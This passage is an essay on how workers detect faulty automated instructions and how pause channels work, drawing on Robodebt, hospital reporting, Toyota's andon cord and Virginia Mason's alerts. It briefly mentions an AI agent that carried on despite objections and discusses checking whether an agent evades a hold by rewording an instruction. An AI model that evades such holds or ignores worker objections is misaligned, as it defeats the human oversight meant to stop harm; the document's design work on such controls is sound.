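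The Robodebt scheme wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. The Royal Commission later found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (APRA, 2024), a summary on the Australian financial regulator's website.

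In this case the recipients were arguably best placed to spot errors, because they knew which months they had worked. A compliance officer could question a particular debt, but she would have needed some legal knowledge to see that the whole method was unlawful. The department could have tested the method far more easily than the recipients did. If even one debt in ten had been false, a random sample of 50 checked against payslips would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one false debt.

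### What hospital staff leave unreported

Horizon and Robodebt may make staff look like better sensors than they are. The most awkward counter-evidence comes from American hospitals. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services looked for harm first and then checked whether anybody had reported it. The study estimated that incident reporting systems captured only 14 per cent of the harm that patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, suffered in hospital.

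Staff did not report the other 86 per cent of the events. They did not perceive 61 per cent of all the events as reportable, and another 25 per cent were of a kind that they commonly reported but had not reported in that instance. HealthExec's *OIG*, a trade-press summary, words these figures as though they were shares of the unreported events, but they add up to 86, so they must be shares of all the events. Staff therefore had not seen about seven in ten of the unreported events as something to report.

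The 14 per cent measures what staff reported, which may be less than what they noticed. A nurse may notice that a patient is confused after a new drug, treat the confusion and write it in the notes without thinking of it as an incident. It can be hard to tell illness from harm caused by treatment, particularly in elderly patients. The reasons given for not reporting are also second-hand, because hospital administrators classified the events, according to *Most hospital errors unreported, HHS says*. Administrators might prefer to think that their staff misunderstood a definition than that they were afraid or had given up on reporting.

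Even so, the study is evidence against running a safety system on voluntary reports. Staff reported only two of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death, the cases one might most expect them to report. With so few events, the true reporting rate could be much higher, but it is still very unlikely to be close to complete. Hospitals also made few changes to policy or practice in response to the reports they did receive.

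A later review, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals had missed half of the harm. This review counted events that hospitals picked up through other surveillance systems as well as through incident reports, so the drop from 86 per cent may mean only that looking in more places finds more harm, which would still be useful to know.

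### Harms that no single worker can see

Even an attentive, experienced worker who reports everything she notices will miss some failures. Suppose a new dosing program doubles the risk of a complication that normally affects one patient in 100. A nurse who cares for 200 such patients a year would see about four cases instead of two. Even without the program, she would see four or more by chance in roughly one year in seven, so she would have no good reason to suspect it. A hospital group with 20,000 such patients would see about 400 cases instead of 200, an increase that chance would almost never produce.

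Unfair treatment is often hard to recognize from a single case. An applicant whom Luna turned down, or a shop assistant on a lower wage, knows about that one decision and perhaps a colleague's. Telling a biased rule from an ordinary disappointment requires comparing many decisions, and in a shop with three employees even the complete record may contain too few.

Workers can miss other harms that happen later or elsewhere. A customer who eats spoiled chicken usually falls ill after leaving the café, and the worker who served it may never find out. If an agent cancels a supplier's orders without warning, the baristas might notice only that the bread now comes from somewhere else. In such cases someone else sees the harm, often someone whose only connection to the workplace is a receipt or an unpaid invoice.

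Repetition can also hide a fault that workers see every day. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a recurring departure from what they first expected. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced how space shuttle engineers kept finding that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle returned safely each time, and they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed after a launch in cold weather, and all seven crew members died. Each step had been small and had seemed justified by earlier flights, and Vaughan did not think the engineers were reckless or knew that they were breaking rules.

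Experienced workers can get used to faults, which is a serious difficulty for the idea of workers as sensors. A worker spots an odd instruction by comparing it with what is normal, and if odd instructions arrive every week, they become normal. This may be why hospital staff did not think some events were reportable, if a complication was so common that it had come to seem part of being in hospital. The Stockholm baristas' shelf of strange purchases kept the faults in view, but treating them as a running joke may also have helped the baristas get used to them. A written threshold does not drift in the same way, although managers can raise it to get rid of the alarms. Newcomers can also notice faults that experienced staff no longer see, but someone has to ask them what surprised them in their first week.

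### Matching the detector to the failure

Workers are probably the best available detectors of failures that are local, quick and visible, especially when the evidence is physical or the instruction contradicts something they know first-hand. The eggs, the dialysis catheter and the branch that suddenly stopped balancing are all examples. A company loses a great deal by waiting for its logs in such cases, because the logs may contain the same error as the instruction.

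Logs are better than workers at catching rare or gradual failures that show up only as a change in a rate, provided they record the outcome as well as the agent's decision. The most useful log may well be a record of workers' reports. One barista who holds an order for chicken might be acting on a personal dislike, but if workers at six branches hold the same order on the same morning, the company should stop it everywhere. The Post Office's helpdesk could have compared reports this way, and an operator of AI-run shops could easily automate the comparison.

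Audits are needed to find faults that everybody has grown used to and harm that staff do not consider reportable. The auditor has to pick cases at random, including ones that nobody complained about, and compare them with evidence from outside the system, such as a payslip or a hand count of the cash. A lawyer or another specialist also has to examine the rule itself, because a system can apply an unlawful rule correctly in every case.

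Outside complaints reveal harms that appear after the customer has gone home. They are also the last resort when an organisation has a stake in believing its software is right, as the Post Office did. But they are slow and put most of the work on people who have already lost money. The postmasters won in court about twenty years after the first complaints.

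## When should a worker's doubt stop the process, and how does a pause channel work?

A worker usually doubts an instruction before she has proof that it is wrong. If the café worker waits for proof that the chicken is off, it may already be in the sandwiches, but if she halts the kitchen every time something seems odd, the café may never serve lunch. How much doubt should justify a stop depends on how much the stop would disrupt and what it might prevent.

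If a worker stops the process because she doubts an instruction, the business pays the cost of the stop, C, whether or not she was right. If she carries on, the business loses p × H on average, where p is the probability that the instruction is faulty and H is the harm a faulty instruction would do. Stopping is therefore cheaper when p is greater than C/H. If a stop costs $1 for every $25 of harm it might prevent, she should stop whenever the chance of a fault is above 4 per cent.

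### One doubt or two

Suppose the agent that runs the café sends 1,000 instructions, of which 20 are faulty. A worker in the kitchen doubts 60 per cent of the faulty ones and 3 per cent of the sound ones, which comes to 12 faulty instructions and about 29 sound ones. Her doubt therefore raises the chance that an instruction is faulty from 2 per cent to 29 per cent (12 out of about 41).

Suppose a hold on one ingredient costs $40, mostly for ten minutes of a manager's time and a few lost sales, and a faulty instruction does $1,000 of harm. Stopping is then worthwhile when the chance that the instruction is faulty exceeds 4 per cent. A single doubt from the worker puts the chance far above that, so the café should stop every time she has one, even though 71 per cent of the stops will be false. Her 41 or so stops cost about $1,660 and prevent $12,000 of harm. Acting on her doubts would remain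 worthwhile even if she doubted nearly ten times as many sound instructions.

If the only way to stop is to close the kitchen for lunch, at a cost of $400, the threshold rises to 40 per cent and one doubt is no longer enough. The same stops would cost about $16,560, more than the harm they prevent. If a colleague with the same detection rates checks each instruction independently, both workers will doubt about seven of the faulty instructions and fewer than one of the sound ones. When both doubt an instruction, there is an 89 per cent chance that it is faulty, which is well above the threshold for closing the kitchen.

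| Rule | Stops per 1,000 instructions | Faults stopped | Net saving if a stop costs $40 | Net saving if a stop costs $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on one doubt | about 41 | 12 | about $10,300 | a loss of about $4,600 |
| Stop only on two doubts | about 8 | about 7 | about $6,900 | about $4,000 |

When a stop costs only $40, insisting on a second opinion from a colleague loses the café about $3,500, because the colleague misses some of the faults that the first worker caught. The café should hold the chicken even if the colleague sniffs it and thinks it is fine, because the chance of a fault is still about 14 per cent, well above the 4 per cent threshold.

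### When the numbers mislead

The 89 per cent figure depends heavily on the two workers forming their doubts independently. Two baristas who smell the same strong marinade may both doubt good chicken, and a barista who has just heard her colleague's worry may adopt it. If the colleague agreed with half of the first worker's false doubts, instead of 3 per cent, two doubts would mean only a 33 per cent chance of a fault, which is too low to justify closing the kitchen. It is therefore better to ask the colleague to look before telling her what the worry is.

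The rule's 4 per cent threshold also applies only if a stop prevents all of the harm. If half the sandwiches have already gone out, a stop may prevent only half of it, and the threshold doubles to 8 per cent. The $40 hold is still worth placing in response to one doubt, as long as it prevents at least about 14 per cent of the harm.

Faults also vary in how much harm they do. Most bad orders waste a few dollars, but a rare one could put a customer in hospital. A worker holding a tub can't weigh these harms, and nobody could tell her the exact value of p, but the owner can set rough thresholds in advance. For example, any doubt about food safety could justify a hold, while a doubt about the number of napkins could go in a message. People disagree about how to price an illness, but when a stop costs $40, it hardly matters whether they choose $10,000 or $1 million.

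The rule makes two further simplifications. It counts each stop separately, so it undervalues a stop that uncovers a wrong use-by date and prevents ten more faulty instructions. It also adds up losses regardless of who bears them, so a barista who would lose a bonus by stopping may carry on when, under the rule, they should stop.

In this example, the café gains more from making a stop cheaper than from making its staff more certain. A $40 hold on one doubt saves about $10,300, while a second opinion before a $400 closure saves about $4,000. The cost of a stop depends on how much of the process halts and how quickly someone comes, and employers can often control both. Toyota has worked for decades on reducing that cost.

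### Toyota's andon, step by step

A worker starts the andon process by calling for help. Toyota's 1992 booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), describes a worker who notices something abnormal and pulls an overhead rope or pushes a button. This lights a numbered lamp on a large signboard, so the supervisor knows where to go. An early version, described in Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), had no rope, only a button that a worker pushed if he expected not to finish in time.

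Workers should pull the cord even if they only suspect a problem, according to Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012), and they can pull it when they are running a few seconds late, according to The Systems Thinker (2010). This low threshold for a call makes sense because a call disrupts work far less than a stop.

A team leader then comes to the station while the line keeps moving. Lean Blog's summary of Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook* puts the time between the pull and a possible stop at roughly 5 to 30 seconds. Usually the leader and the worker fix the problem in that time, so the leader pulls the cord again, the light goes from yellow back to green, and the line never stops.

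The café could copy this step. Suppose closing the kitchen still costs $400, but a supervisor can first check each doubtful instruction for $20 and is always right. Checking about 41 doubts costs some $830, and the 12 necessary closures cost $4,800. The café then saves about $6,400, compared with about $4,000 if it waits for two doubts before closing and a loss if it closes after one. A real supervisor would sometimes be wrong, but the example shows why it helps to separate raising a doubt from stopping work.

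If the problem persists, the line stops at the next fixed position, where each worker has finished one complete job. Stopping in the middle of a job would interrupt everyone else on the line, and the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* warns that this could itself cause mistakes, such as incorrect assembly. The fixed position is therefore the line's safe state. The line stops there automatically unless somebody has solved the problem, so the car does not move on with the fault in it even if the team leader is away or too slow.

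The stop also halts only part of the line. Toyota divides its assembly lines into segments and keeps a few cars between them as a buffer, so the next segment can keep working for a while. Flinchbaugh's *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, a teaching case from MIT, uses segments of 33 workstations and, based on Toyota data, assumes one line stop for every 550 completed jobs. At that rate, if stops are independent, a 33-station segment will stop in about 6 per cent of work cycles. Without buffers, a line of 500 stations would stop in about 60 per cent of them. Buffers take up money and floor space, and Flinchbaugh notes that they also slow production and make problems harder to solve, which is why Toyota keeps them small.

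AllAboutLean's *Evolution of Toyota Assembly Line Layout* describes Toyota's Motomachi plant in 2014, where the assembly line was divided into short segments. A stop usually involved about 14 workers, and workers in other segments noticed only if it lasted more than four or five cycles, or around ten minutes at the pace the visitor measured. Workers were also less reluctant to stop the line, because they no longer inconvenienced hundreds of people they barely knew.

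Toyota had gone further at a plant it opened on the island of Kyushu in the early 1990s, where it divided the main line into 11 segments of about 20 people. Toyota's *Rapid Growth of the Japanese Market and Development of the Lexus*, part of the company's official history, reports nearly 80 per cent fewer defects and 10 per cent higher productivity than on conventional lines. These are the company's own figures. The plant also changed its automation and how it grouped tasks, so the segments probably don't account for all of the improvement.

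One worker pulling the andon cord does not halt the whole factory, although many people believe it does, partly because of Toyota's own account. Toyota UK's *Andon* says that activating the alert "automatically halts production", but when a reader asked about this, the company replied that there is first a period to fix the problem. Meyer's *JKE Day 1*, a visitor's account of the Kyushu plant, describes shutting down the whole factory as a separate, higher-level decision, which managers could reach within about three minutes of the first signal.

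Workers also pull the cord too often for every pull to shut down the factory. Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky pulled it about 2,000 times a week, according to a BBC report quoted in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). Gemba Academy, a training company, cites a Toyota virtual tour that put the figure for its Kentucky plant at 5,000 a day. These figures differ more than tenfold and may count different things, but even at the lower rate, a plant that stopped completely at each pull would build very few cars.

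Toyota says that work does not resume until someone has resolved the problem. Lean Blog mentions an audible alarm that signals workers to begin again. Restarting a segment takes time because the workers don't all start at once.

Afterwards, the team leader looks for the cause by asking "why?" about five times. At the café, this might lead from sour chicken to a warm fridge, then to an open door and finally to a worn seal. If the café only threw out the chicken, the fridge would stay warm and next week's chicken would spoil too.

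Andon has limits that a café or hospital would soon run into. It suits short, repeated jobs with a clear standard, where faults usually show within a minute or so. It does much less to catch a bad plan, since workers can assemble a poorly designed part perfectly. It also needs people who are free to respond. Flinchbaugh describes team leaders who each support only 6 to 10 workers, which is expensive. According to Lean Blog, when Ford set up a similar role at its truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, its finance department threatened to abolish the role unless it proved its value. Liker and Meier advise companies not to let workers stop the line until this support is in place.

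### Virginia Mason's patient safety alerts

In 2002, executives from Virginia Mason, a medical centre in Seattle, visited Toyota in Japan and decided to build a similar system. Until then, staff had filled in incident reports that could sit on a shelf for months. Under the new system, anyone could call a patient safety alert, and a senior executive had to drop other work and respond. Some people feared that mistakes in health care were so common that, as the quality chief Cathie Furman put it, "we would never get the line started again". The Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a book chapter about the programme, describes what happened.

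The hospital first tried to reserve alerts for significant events. Staff and executives often disagreed about which events were significant, and the time they spent deciding delayed repairs. In February 2005 the hospital began to treat every event involving a patient's safety or well-being as an alert, and executives sorted the alerts by severity. About 1 per cent were red, mostly for serious or potentially serious harm, and 8 per cent were orange. The rest were yellow and could be as minor as an out-of-date tuna sandwich.

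This was a sensible change. A nurse is well placed to notice a problem but may not know how serious it is, so asking her to judge its severity before she calls makes calling harder at the worst moment. But the change also means that most alerts report a problem without stopping any work. In one example the hospital gives, an employee called in a loose strip of tape on a staircase and found it fixed the next day, which may well have prevented a fall.

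An alert can also halt treatment. In the best-known case, a nurse about to give chemotherapy noticed that the patient had not had two tests that the protocol required, one of them a heart scan. The doctor told her to go ahead anyway. She called the chief of cancer services, who told the doctor that the nurse was right. The doctor then phoned the nurse and berated her, so she called the chief again, and he issued an alert about the doctor's conduct. The hospital took the doctor off duty while it investigated.

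In a later version, the Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*, the nurse issued both alerts herself. In both versions, unlike Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, she had a way to reach someone who outranked the doctor without going through him.

The system also failed badly on 4 November 2004, when staff injected a patient named Mary McClinton with chlorhexidine, a skin antiseptic they had mistaken for contrast dye. McClinton died 19 days later. The antiseptic, the dye and a salt solution were all clear liquids in identical steel bowls on the same table. Some people had seen the table before that day and wondered whether it was safe, but had not raised the matter. *Hospitals taking safety cues from manufacturers* (Smerd, 2007) quotes the hospital's admission in a memo that "many were aware of the hazard".

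By the start of that year, informal surveys had found that all staff knew what an alert was and that about a third had reported one. A channel that everyone knows about may therefore still miss a fatal hazard. The hospital later replaced the bowl of antiseptic with swab sticks, which nobody can draw into a syringe. Removing the hazard is more reliable than expecting a worker to stop the process every time it appears.

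In a 2007 journal article, Furman and the physician Robert Caplan called the alerts "the single most important tool to make our care safer". The hospital's later figures seem to support this. Staff reported the 50,000th alert in September 2014 and were averaging 879 a month by the end of the year. Professional liability claims fell by 74 per cent between May 2005 and May 2015. In a 2013 survey, 80 per cent of respondents said staff speak up freely about risks to patients.

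We can't tell from these figures how much safer the alerts made patients. The number of alerts would have jumped in 2005 even if nobody had behaved differently, because every ordinary incident report became an alert. The fall in claims is stronger evidence, but claims could have fallen without any fall in injuries, because the hospital had also begun to apologise promptly and to cover the extra costs of the harm. Furman herself says that patients mostly sue because they want an apology and reassurance that it won't happen again. The hospital also made safety its only organisational goal for 2005 and tied executives' pay to it.

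A comparison with similar hospitals over the same years would have helped to separate these effects. *A critical review of the research literature on Six Sigma*, which also examined hospital programmes modelled on Toyota's, found that most of the studies lacked statistical analysis and an adequate comparison group. The case for Virginia Mason's system therefore rests more on how it works than on its results. The system shows that a large hospital can answer hundreds of alerts a month without the standstill people had feared.

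### Stop-work authority

Stop-work authority is an employer's rule that any worker may, and should, stop work that seems unsafe. Contractors use it at building and industrial sites. SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers, cites Eric Bertolet, a contractor's safety manager, on how a typical programme works. The worker stops the job and tells the supervisor and anyone else affected. They investigate together, correct any hazard, and have a qualified person confirm the correction. A designated person restarts the work, and managers later review what happened.

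At Toyota, the worker calls for help, and the line stops only if nobody can solve the problem in time. Under stop-work authority, the worker stops first and discusses the problem afterwards. Stopping first makes sense when waiting for a supervisor could do much more harm than a pause would. If a colleague is about to step onto a loose scaffold, for example, the harm could be enormous and may be seconds away, while pausing one job causes little disruption.

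SHRM's version also covers disagreement that continues after the investigation. If everyone else thinks the work is safe and the worker who stopped it does not, the employer should move her to another job "with absolutely no retribution". This protects her without giving her a permanent veto. It protects other people less, because her colleagues carry on with work that may be unsafe. An employer should at least record her objection and look at it again if another worker raises the same one.

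Bertolet calls stop-work authority a last line of defence that workers should use "sparingly", and sees frequent stops as a sign of deeper safety problems. Toyota, by contrast, would find it strange if workers rarely pulled the andon cord. These views are compatible because the signals mean different things. An andon call may concern a bolt that won't go in straight, while a worker who stops work on a scaffold thinks someone could get hurt. At Virginia Mason, a high number of yellow alerts may be healthy even though a high number of red ones is not.

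A rule of this kind permits workers to stop work, but often without the support that andon provides, such as a button, a promised response time or a team leader who is free to come. It is also designed for hazards that people can see at a worksite. If an agent keeps sending the same bad instruction to fifty cafés, a worker who stops work in one café doesn't stop it in the others.

### Designing a pause channel for automated instructions

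An employer first has to decide how many automated instructions a hold should stop. A narrow hold disrupts little, so workers can place it on slight evidence, but one that is too narrow misses the fault. If a worker holds a single message about a batch of chicken, the agent may send another an hour later. If she halts the whole agent, the café may run out of milk because nobody has ordered it. It seems best to hold every instruction that uses that batch and let everything else continue. If three unrelated instructions turn out to be faulty on the same morning, the problem is probably with the agent, and a wider halt makes sense.

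The hold should cover the agent's actions as well as its messages. If the agent has already told a supplier to deliver more chicken, or scheduled a lunchtime promotion for the sandwiches, blocking its next message to staff will not undo either. Somebody needs to list such actions before an emergency, along with a way to suspend each one.

A safe state may not last long. A disputed supplier order can usually wait until the afternoon, but a shift schedule can't wait past the start of the shift. The employer can choose a safe state for most cases in advance and print it next to the hold button, so the worker doesn't have to come up with one while customers are queuing.

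The person who answers must be able to find out what the worker saw and act on it. A manager who can throw out the chicken is more useful than an engineer who can only restart the software, although some faults need both. The answer also needs to come quickly, because a longer hold costs more. The café's ten-minute hold cost $4 a minute, and at that rate a hold on one doubt costs more than it is expected to save after about 72 minutes. A slow manager can therefore make a hold lose money even if the worker was right to call it.

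A pause channel also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. Toyota's line stops by default, while the agent at Andon Market carried on until an engineer acted. Toyota's default is better whenever waiting is safe, because it puts pressure on the person who is supposed to respond. If holds lapsed after ten minutes, a busy manager could defeat the channel by ignoring it.

Lifting a hold should be harder than placing it. Any worker can place one, but whoever lifts it should have examined the evidence, or spoken to someone who has, and should record the reason and tell the worker. A shift manager could lift a hold on a tub of chicken, and someone more senior could lift one for a fault that affects every branch. Virginia Mason went further and let only the hospital's board close its red alerts. That would be too slow for a café at lunchtime, but an employer can lift a hold quickly and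 keep the investigation open for longer.

The agent should not be able to receive, judge or lift the hold. The worker most needs the channel when the agent is wrong, which is also when the agent is least likely to handle her objection properly. It may check the chicken against the same stock record that misled it, or agree with her and then lose track of the conversation, as Luna lost track of its handbook.

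A channel's average reliability can therefore be misleading. Suppose the agent passes on 95 per cent of objections overall but only half of those about faulty instructions. Of the worker's 12 justified doubts, 6 would reach a manager, and the harm prevented would fall from $12,000 to $6,000. The manager could not easily notice this, since he would never see the other six.

A separate program between the agent and the systems that carry out its decisions could enforce the hold. When a worker presses the button, this program blocks any instruction the hold covers and alerts a person directly. The agent can see the hold, so it can adjust its plans, and it can give the reasons for its original instruction. But it cannot lift the hold or mark the matter as resolved. The employer should also check whether the agent gets around a hold by rewording the instruction, for example by describing the same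 chicken as "poultry".

Employers should test the button regularly, including at night and when the agent is switched off. A monthly test call from each branch would show how long people take to answer and let new staff try the channel before they need it.

### Are false stops ruinous?

If each stop closes the kitchen, acting on every doubt loses the café money, so managers have good reason to worry about false stops. But the employer can usually make the stop smaller or send someone to check first, and either change would turn the loss into a gain.

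Carrying on can also lead to a bigger stop later. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) contrasts Toyota's brief halts at one station with a truck plant in Sterling Heights that had to stop entirely to work through a backlog of trucks it had already built wrong. The case shows that a factory can keep its line running and still lose the time later, but one comparison by an advocate of Toyota's methods doesn't show that early stops are always cheaper.

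Answering the calls takes staff. A chain of fifty cafés like the one in the example, each receiving 1,000 instructions a month, would get about 2,070 holds a month. At ten minutes each, they would take about 345 hours, or the work of roughly two full-time managers. That cost is small compared with $600,000 of prevented harm, but it still has to be budgeted for, particularly in a company that adopted AI agents to employ fewer managers.

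The more serious risk is that the people who answer get used to false stops and begin to approve everything. If they release every hold after a glance, the company is paying for a pause channel that doesn't protect it. The employer can occasionally send them a hold on an instruction it knows is faulty and see whether they catch it. It can also reduce false stops by giving workers better information. For example, if the café's app shows when the chicken arrived and how warm the fridge was overnight, a barista may be able to resolve her own doubt.

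### Processes that are dangerous to halt

Stopping can itself do harm, for example when an aircraft is in flight or a patient is on the operating table. The basic rule leaves this harm out. If stopping does an average harm of D in addition to its ordinary cost C, the worker should stop only when p × H is greater than C + D.

Suppose that the café's agent reduces the cooling in the cold room and a worker doubts the new setting. Given her doubt alone, the expected harm of carrying on is $290. If her hold button switched the cooling off, it would spoil $300 of stock on top of the usual $40, so she would do better not to press it. If the button instead returned the room to yesterday's temperature, it would spoil nothing, and she should press it. Whether she should act on the same doubt therefore depends on the safe state the employer chooses.

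For processes like this, a pause should mean switching to a safer way to continue. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot can fly the plane by hand, and a nurse who distrusts an automated dosing program can return to the last doctor-approved dose while waiting for the doctor. This works only if the fallback is ready and somebody still knows how to use it, so staff have to practise it. Sometimes it is best to finish the current step and then stop, as Toyota's line does.

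A few processes have no good fallback, and the harm begins as soon as someone carries out the instruction. An injection is an example, because nobody can take the drug back out. A pause channel comes too late for these processes, so a qualified person should approve the instruction before it reaches the worker, and the worker should still be able to refuse it.

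## Why do workers who may stop the work so often carry on?

Staff at Virginia Mason knew how to call a safety alert, but nobody called one about the bowls of clear liquid before the injection that killed Mary McClinton. Two Australian studies of stop-work decisions suggest that how an employer arranges the work matters at least as much as most people's lack of courage, the usual explanation for not speaking up.

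*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. Many companies give their workers stop-work authority, but the participants still sometimes found it hard to stop. They feared how others would respond, disagreed about how risky a job was, and wondered whether anyone would find them credible. Job security and experience also mattered. Support from managers and teammates made stopping easier, as did a written policy, because workers could cite it as their reason.

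Focus groups collect what people remember and are willing to say in front of colleagues, which probably favours dramatic cases. David Provan, who worked on the study, acknowledged in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that his team never saw anyone decide to stop work.

For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), Havinga spent three months at a water utility and rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all. He became interested in stopping when he overheard two newcomers discussing which jobs to hand back. The study counted a stop whenever a crew decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with the usual crew, or considered doing so.

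By that definition, stops were routine. Operators who worked alone handed over some or all of the work on almost half their jobs, and more than half of the observed days included a stop. Operators typically stopped because the job needed a bigger crew, would run past the end of the shift, or would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. They mostly did not think of these stops as safety decisions.

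The definition is broad, and handing a leak to a larger crew takes much less courage than halting a job that a supervisor wants finished. Havinga accepted on the podcast that some stop decisions are difficult. The study is most useful for explaining why the easy ones were easy. The dispatchers could send someone else, so the job still got done. Crews told the dispatchers what the next crew would need and did not have to convince anyone. The operators most often mentioned whether people listened to their concerns. They also knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not been punished.

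Crews were more inclined to carry on if an urgent job had no replacement crew, if a customer had no water, or if they had already dug a hole that somebody could fall into. They also knew that an unfinished job meant more work for a colleague. Operators at the most remote depot mentioned this most, probably because they were more likely to hear what had happened to a job they had handed back. A worker may continue out of consideration for other people, and an employer who assumes that workers hesitate to stop only out of fear will miss this.

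Written rules had surprisingly little effect. Five of the six crews said at least one safety checklist they had filled in that day contained items they considered impossible. Some ticked these items anyway, some left them blank and some crossed them out, but they all did the work in much the same way. Havinga saw only one checklist requirement lead to a stop, when an operator realised a job lay inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. The dispatchers could arrange an observer, so waiting made the job safer. Stopping over an impossible item would have left the next crew with the same problem.

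### Fear, futility and unspoken rules

Workers may keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking up or because they think it would change nothing. These reasons call for different remedies, since a promise of protection does little for a worker who thinks her manager will ignore her.

Some of the reluctance is not fully deliberate. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) found that beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate are widespread and taken for granted. They identified such beliefs through interviews at a large corporation, then surveyed people elsewhere to see whether they held them too. In two further studies, they developed questionnaire measures of five of the beliefs. These were distinct from related ideas and helped explain silence beyond what other factors already explained.

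A reader's summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five. In plain words, they are roughly as follows:

- The boss identifies with the way things are done and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up will have bad consequences for you.

The belief that one needs solid data before acting is especially harmful if workers are supposed to act as sensors. In the café example, a single doubt was enough to justify a $40 hold, and a barista who waits for proof will miss most of the faults she could have stopped. Brooke Levitt, the nurse with the order for 39 pills, had only a suspicion, while the computer seemed to have plenty of data.

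People who follow these rules may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the two researchers as saying that sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." This may explain why people also keep harmless ideas to themselves. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson describes interviews with more than 230 employees of a multinational technology company, who held back both bad news and suggestions for improving a process.

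The questionnaires cannot show that the beliefs cause the silence, because people who have kept quiet for years may adopt the beliefs to justify it. But *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes the beliefs as learned from dealing with authority over time. If so, new recruits bring them from previous jobs, and an employer can't remove them by announcing on the first morning that everyone may stop the line.

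Hiring people whose backgrounds suggest boldness is unlikely to be a simple solution either. Detert, Burris and Harrison (2010), in *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, found no statistical differences by gender, education or income in how much 439 full-time employees kept to themselves.

Workers may also carry on because they doubt that a report will change anything. Suppose the café's agent keeps sending staff to the wrong fridge, and a worker loses two minutes each shift finding the right one, or 200 minutes over the next 100 shifts. Reporting the fault takes her 15 minutes, and she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone will fix it. She can expect to save only 10 minutes by reporting it, so she is better off saying nothing. But if the same fault affects fifty cafés, her report would save the chain an expected 500 minutes, so the chain would be better off if she made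 it. If she thought the chance of a repair was 50 per cent, she could expect to save 100 minutes herself, and the report would be worth her while too.

### Silent repair

Workers who carry on will often fix the problem themselves, without telling anyone, rather than follow the faulty instruction. Such repairs can be hard to discourage because they look like good work.

*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, draws on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The nurses constantly ran into missing supplies, late medicines and incomplete information. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, which solved her problem but may have created one for the nurses there. Nurses did something about the cause of a problem only about 7 per cent of the time, even though the study counted simply telling someone responsible.

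Tucker and Edmondson attributed this partly to qualities that hospitals admire. The hospitals encouraged nurses to solve problems themselves, and efficient staffing left little time for anything beyond patient care. Managers who had stepped back to empower their staff were often not there to hear about problems. A nurse who kept reporting missing linen might also have looked less competent than one who found some without reporting the shortage.

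Silent repair is more dangerous when it defeats a safety check. In hospitals that use barcodes to check medicines, a nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the drug, and the computer warns her if they don't match. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Ross Koppel and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at five hospitals and examined the systems' override records. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, and found that nurses had overridden alerts for 4.2 per cent of patients and 10.3 per cent of medications.

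Many of the causes were mundane, such as torn or smudged barcodes, soaked or missing wristbands, dead batteries and dropped wireless connections. A nurse with a patient in pain and a scanner that won't read the label has a good reason to find another way. Some staff kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts or door frames and scanned those instead. The computer then recorded a correct match, although nobody had checked the patient's identity.

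The counts of 15 and 31 measure how varied the workarounds were, not how often each one happened or how many patients it harmed. The override rates don't measure errors either, since a nurse may override an alert because the computer is wrong. Copied barcodes would not appear as overrides at all, so a manager who relied on the log would miss the disagreements that nurses handled this way.

At the water utility, a ticked checklist item could also mean either that a crew had met a requirement or that they had thought it impossible and ticked it to get on with the job. Havinga and colleagues describe the same weakness in daily vehicle checks. One operator said a two-person crew would need two hours to do them all thoroughly, and crews doubted they had the skill to judge some of the parts. The checks that took longest or needed the most knowledge sometimes got less attention than the others.

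An agent that directs work is especially easy to mislead in this way. If the baristas work around the sour chicken without reporting it, the agent may see only that lunch went out on time and might even treat the day as evidence that its planning works.

### What automated direction adds

Some of the unspoken rules should weaken if the boss is a machine, as they seem to have for the Stockholm baristas. But the machine acts for the people who chose or built it, and a worker may worry about embarrassing them instead. The demand for solid data may well grow stronger, since the machine seems to have all of it.

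The 2026 interviews by Lee and colleagues offer some evidence on this. In five of the 16 workers' jobs, software played what the researchers call a manager role, meaning that workers were expected to follow its output and had to justify departing from it. These workers said the system was presumed correct. At one chain, someone came in about once a week to check that the crew was following the schedule, and an employee compared this to having a new manager. A recruiting director said his team usually followed the AI's recommendation unless someone had a very strong reason to object.

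The presumption puts the burden of proof on the worker who wants to stop, when a pause channel needs it to fall on whoever wants to carry on. In the café, a hold is justified whenever the chance of a fault is above 4 per cent, but a worker may need to be nearly certain if her colleagues expect a very strong reason before anyone departs from the agent's plan. Having to explain herself each time may be enough to keep her from stopping, even if nobody forbids it.

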